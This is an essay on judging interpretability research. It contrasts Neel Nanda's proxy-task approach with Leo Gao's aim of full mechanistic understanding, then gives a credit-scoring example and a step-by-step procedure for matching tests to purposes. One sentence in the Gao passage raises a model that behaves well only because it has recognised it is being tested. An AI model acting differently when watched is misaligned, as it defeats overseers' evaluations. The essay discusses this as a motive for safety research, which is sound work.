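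Neel Nanda prefers to judge interpretability work by what it achieves. In December 2025 he announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works on problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. He recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. He also advises researchers who follow their curiosity to set a time limit and finish with a proxy task as a check.

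This approach has a clear zero point, the best result anyone can get without the interpretability method. It is a weak measure of understanding, because a method can succeed without explaining anything, as prompting did on *AxBench*. This weakness need not matter to Nanda, whose aim is to solve the problem. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also worried that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a predictable use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

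Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued the opposite the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand fully how networks work, and sees progress in the increasingly simple and faithful circuits researchers are finding. He gives two reasons for pursuing full understanding, one of which is that knowing the mechanism makes it easier to decide between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. For example, a model might behave well in a test because it is reliable or because it has recognised the test, and a method could score equally well on today's proxy tasks in both cases.

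A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks what full understanding would mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about the system, it seems unattainable, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold. The commenter imagines that Gao might reply with a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question given a lot of time. This goal needs a time limit, because with enough time a person could answer any question about outputs by doing the network's arithmetic by hand.

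*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side gets something important right and misses something, and it credits the pragmatic side with tying research to actual behaviour and data. Nanda's and Gao's tests conflict less than their aims do. A proxy task measures whether a method helped, while a circuit test measures whether an explanation is right, so someone who needs to know both has to run both tests.

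### Choosing tests by purpose

Shanklin and colleagues use the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants to show how the choice between measures can depend on their purpose. Each notice lists the main reasons for the refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method, based on Shapley values, splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to card use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

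The list is sensible if the lender only has to divide responsibility for the score. But correcting either item in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything on the notice. The notice would give an applicant whose card use was misreported no reason to check it, so a notice meant to help applicants find errors needs a different measure.

The same reasoning applies to explanations of whole networks:

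| Purpose | Test that should count most | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on unusual inputs | Readers' predictions on inputs of that kind | Readers who know only the task |
| Repairing a fault or removing an ability | Edits, scored with their side effects | Simpler fixes, such as a changed prompt or sampling setting |
| Claiming a particular mechanism | Swaps that should produce a specific new answer | A rival explanation, and a network with random weights |
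| Ruling out a rare failure | A proof, or a mechanistic estimate if a guarantee isn't necessary | Direct testing at the same cost |
| Documenting a system for a regulator | A circuit test under many reasonable settings | The statement a second analyst would file |

A judge could then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision that the explanation will support, and fix the behaviour, the inputs and the tolerated error accordingly.
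2. Choose the test closest to that decision and set the pass mark before seeing any scores.
3. Measure the zero point on the same inputs. A score of 80% means little if someone with no explanation would get 79%.
4. Add a second test with a different weakness. An opaque copy can recover nearly all the loss, for example, but readers can't predict anything from it. Two tests that the same opaque copy would pass add little to each other.
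5. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings. Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if it is the most common one and accounts for a set share of the analyses. His most lenient threshold was 80%, and the most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41.1%.
6. If the scores still conflict, check whether they answer different questions. If they don't, look for an intervention on which the rival explanations predict different results, and run it.
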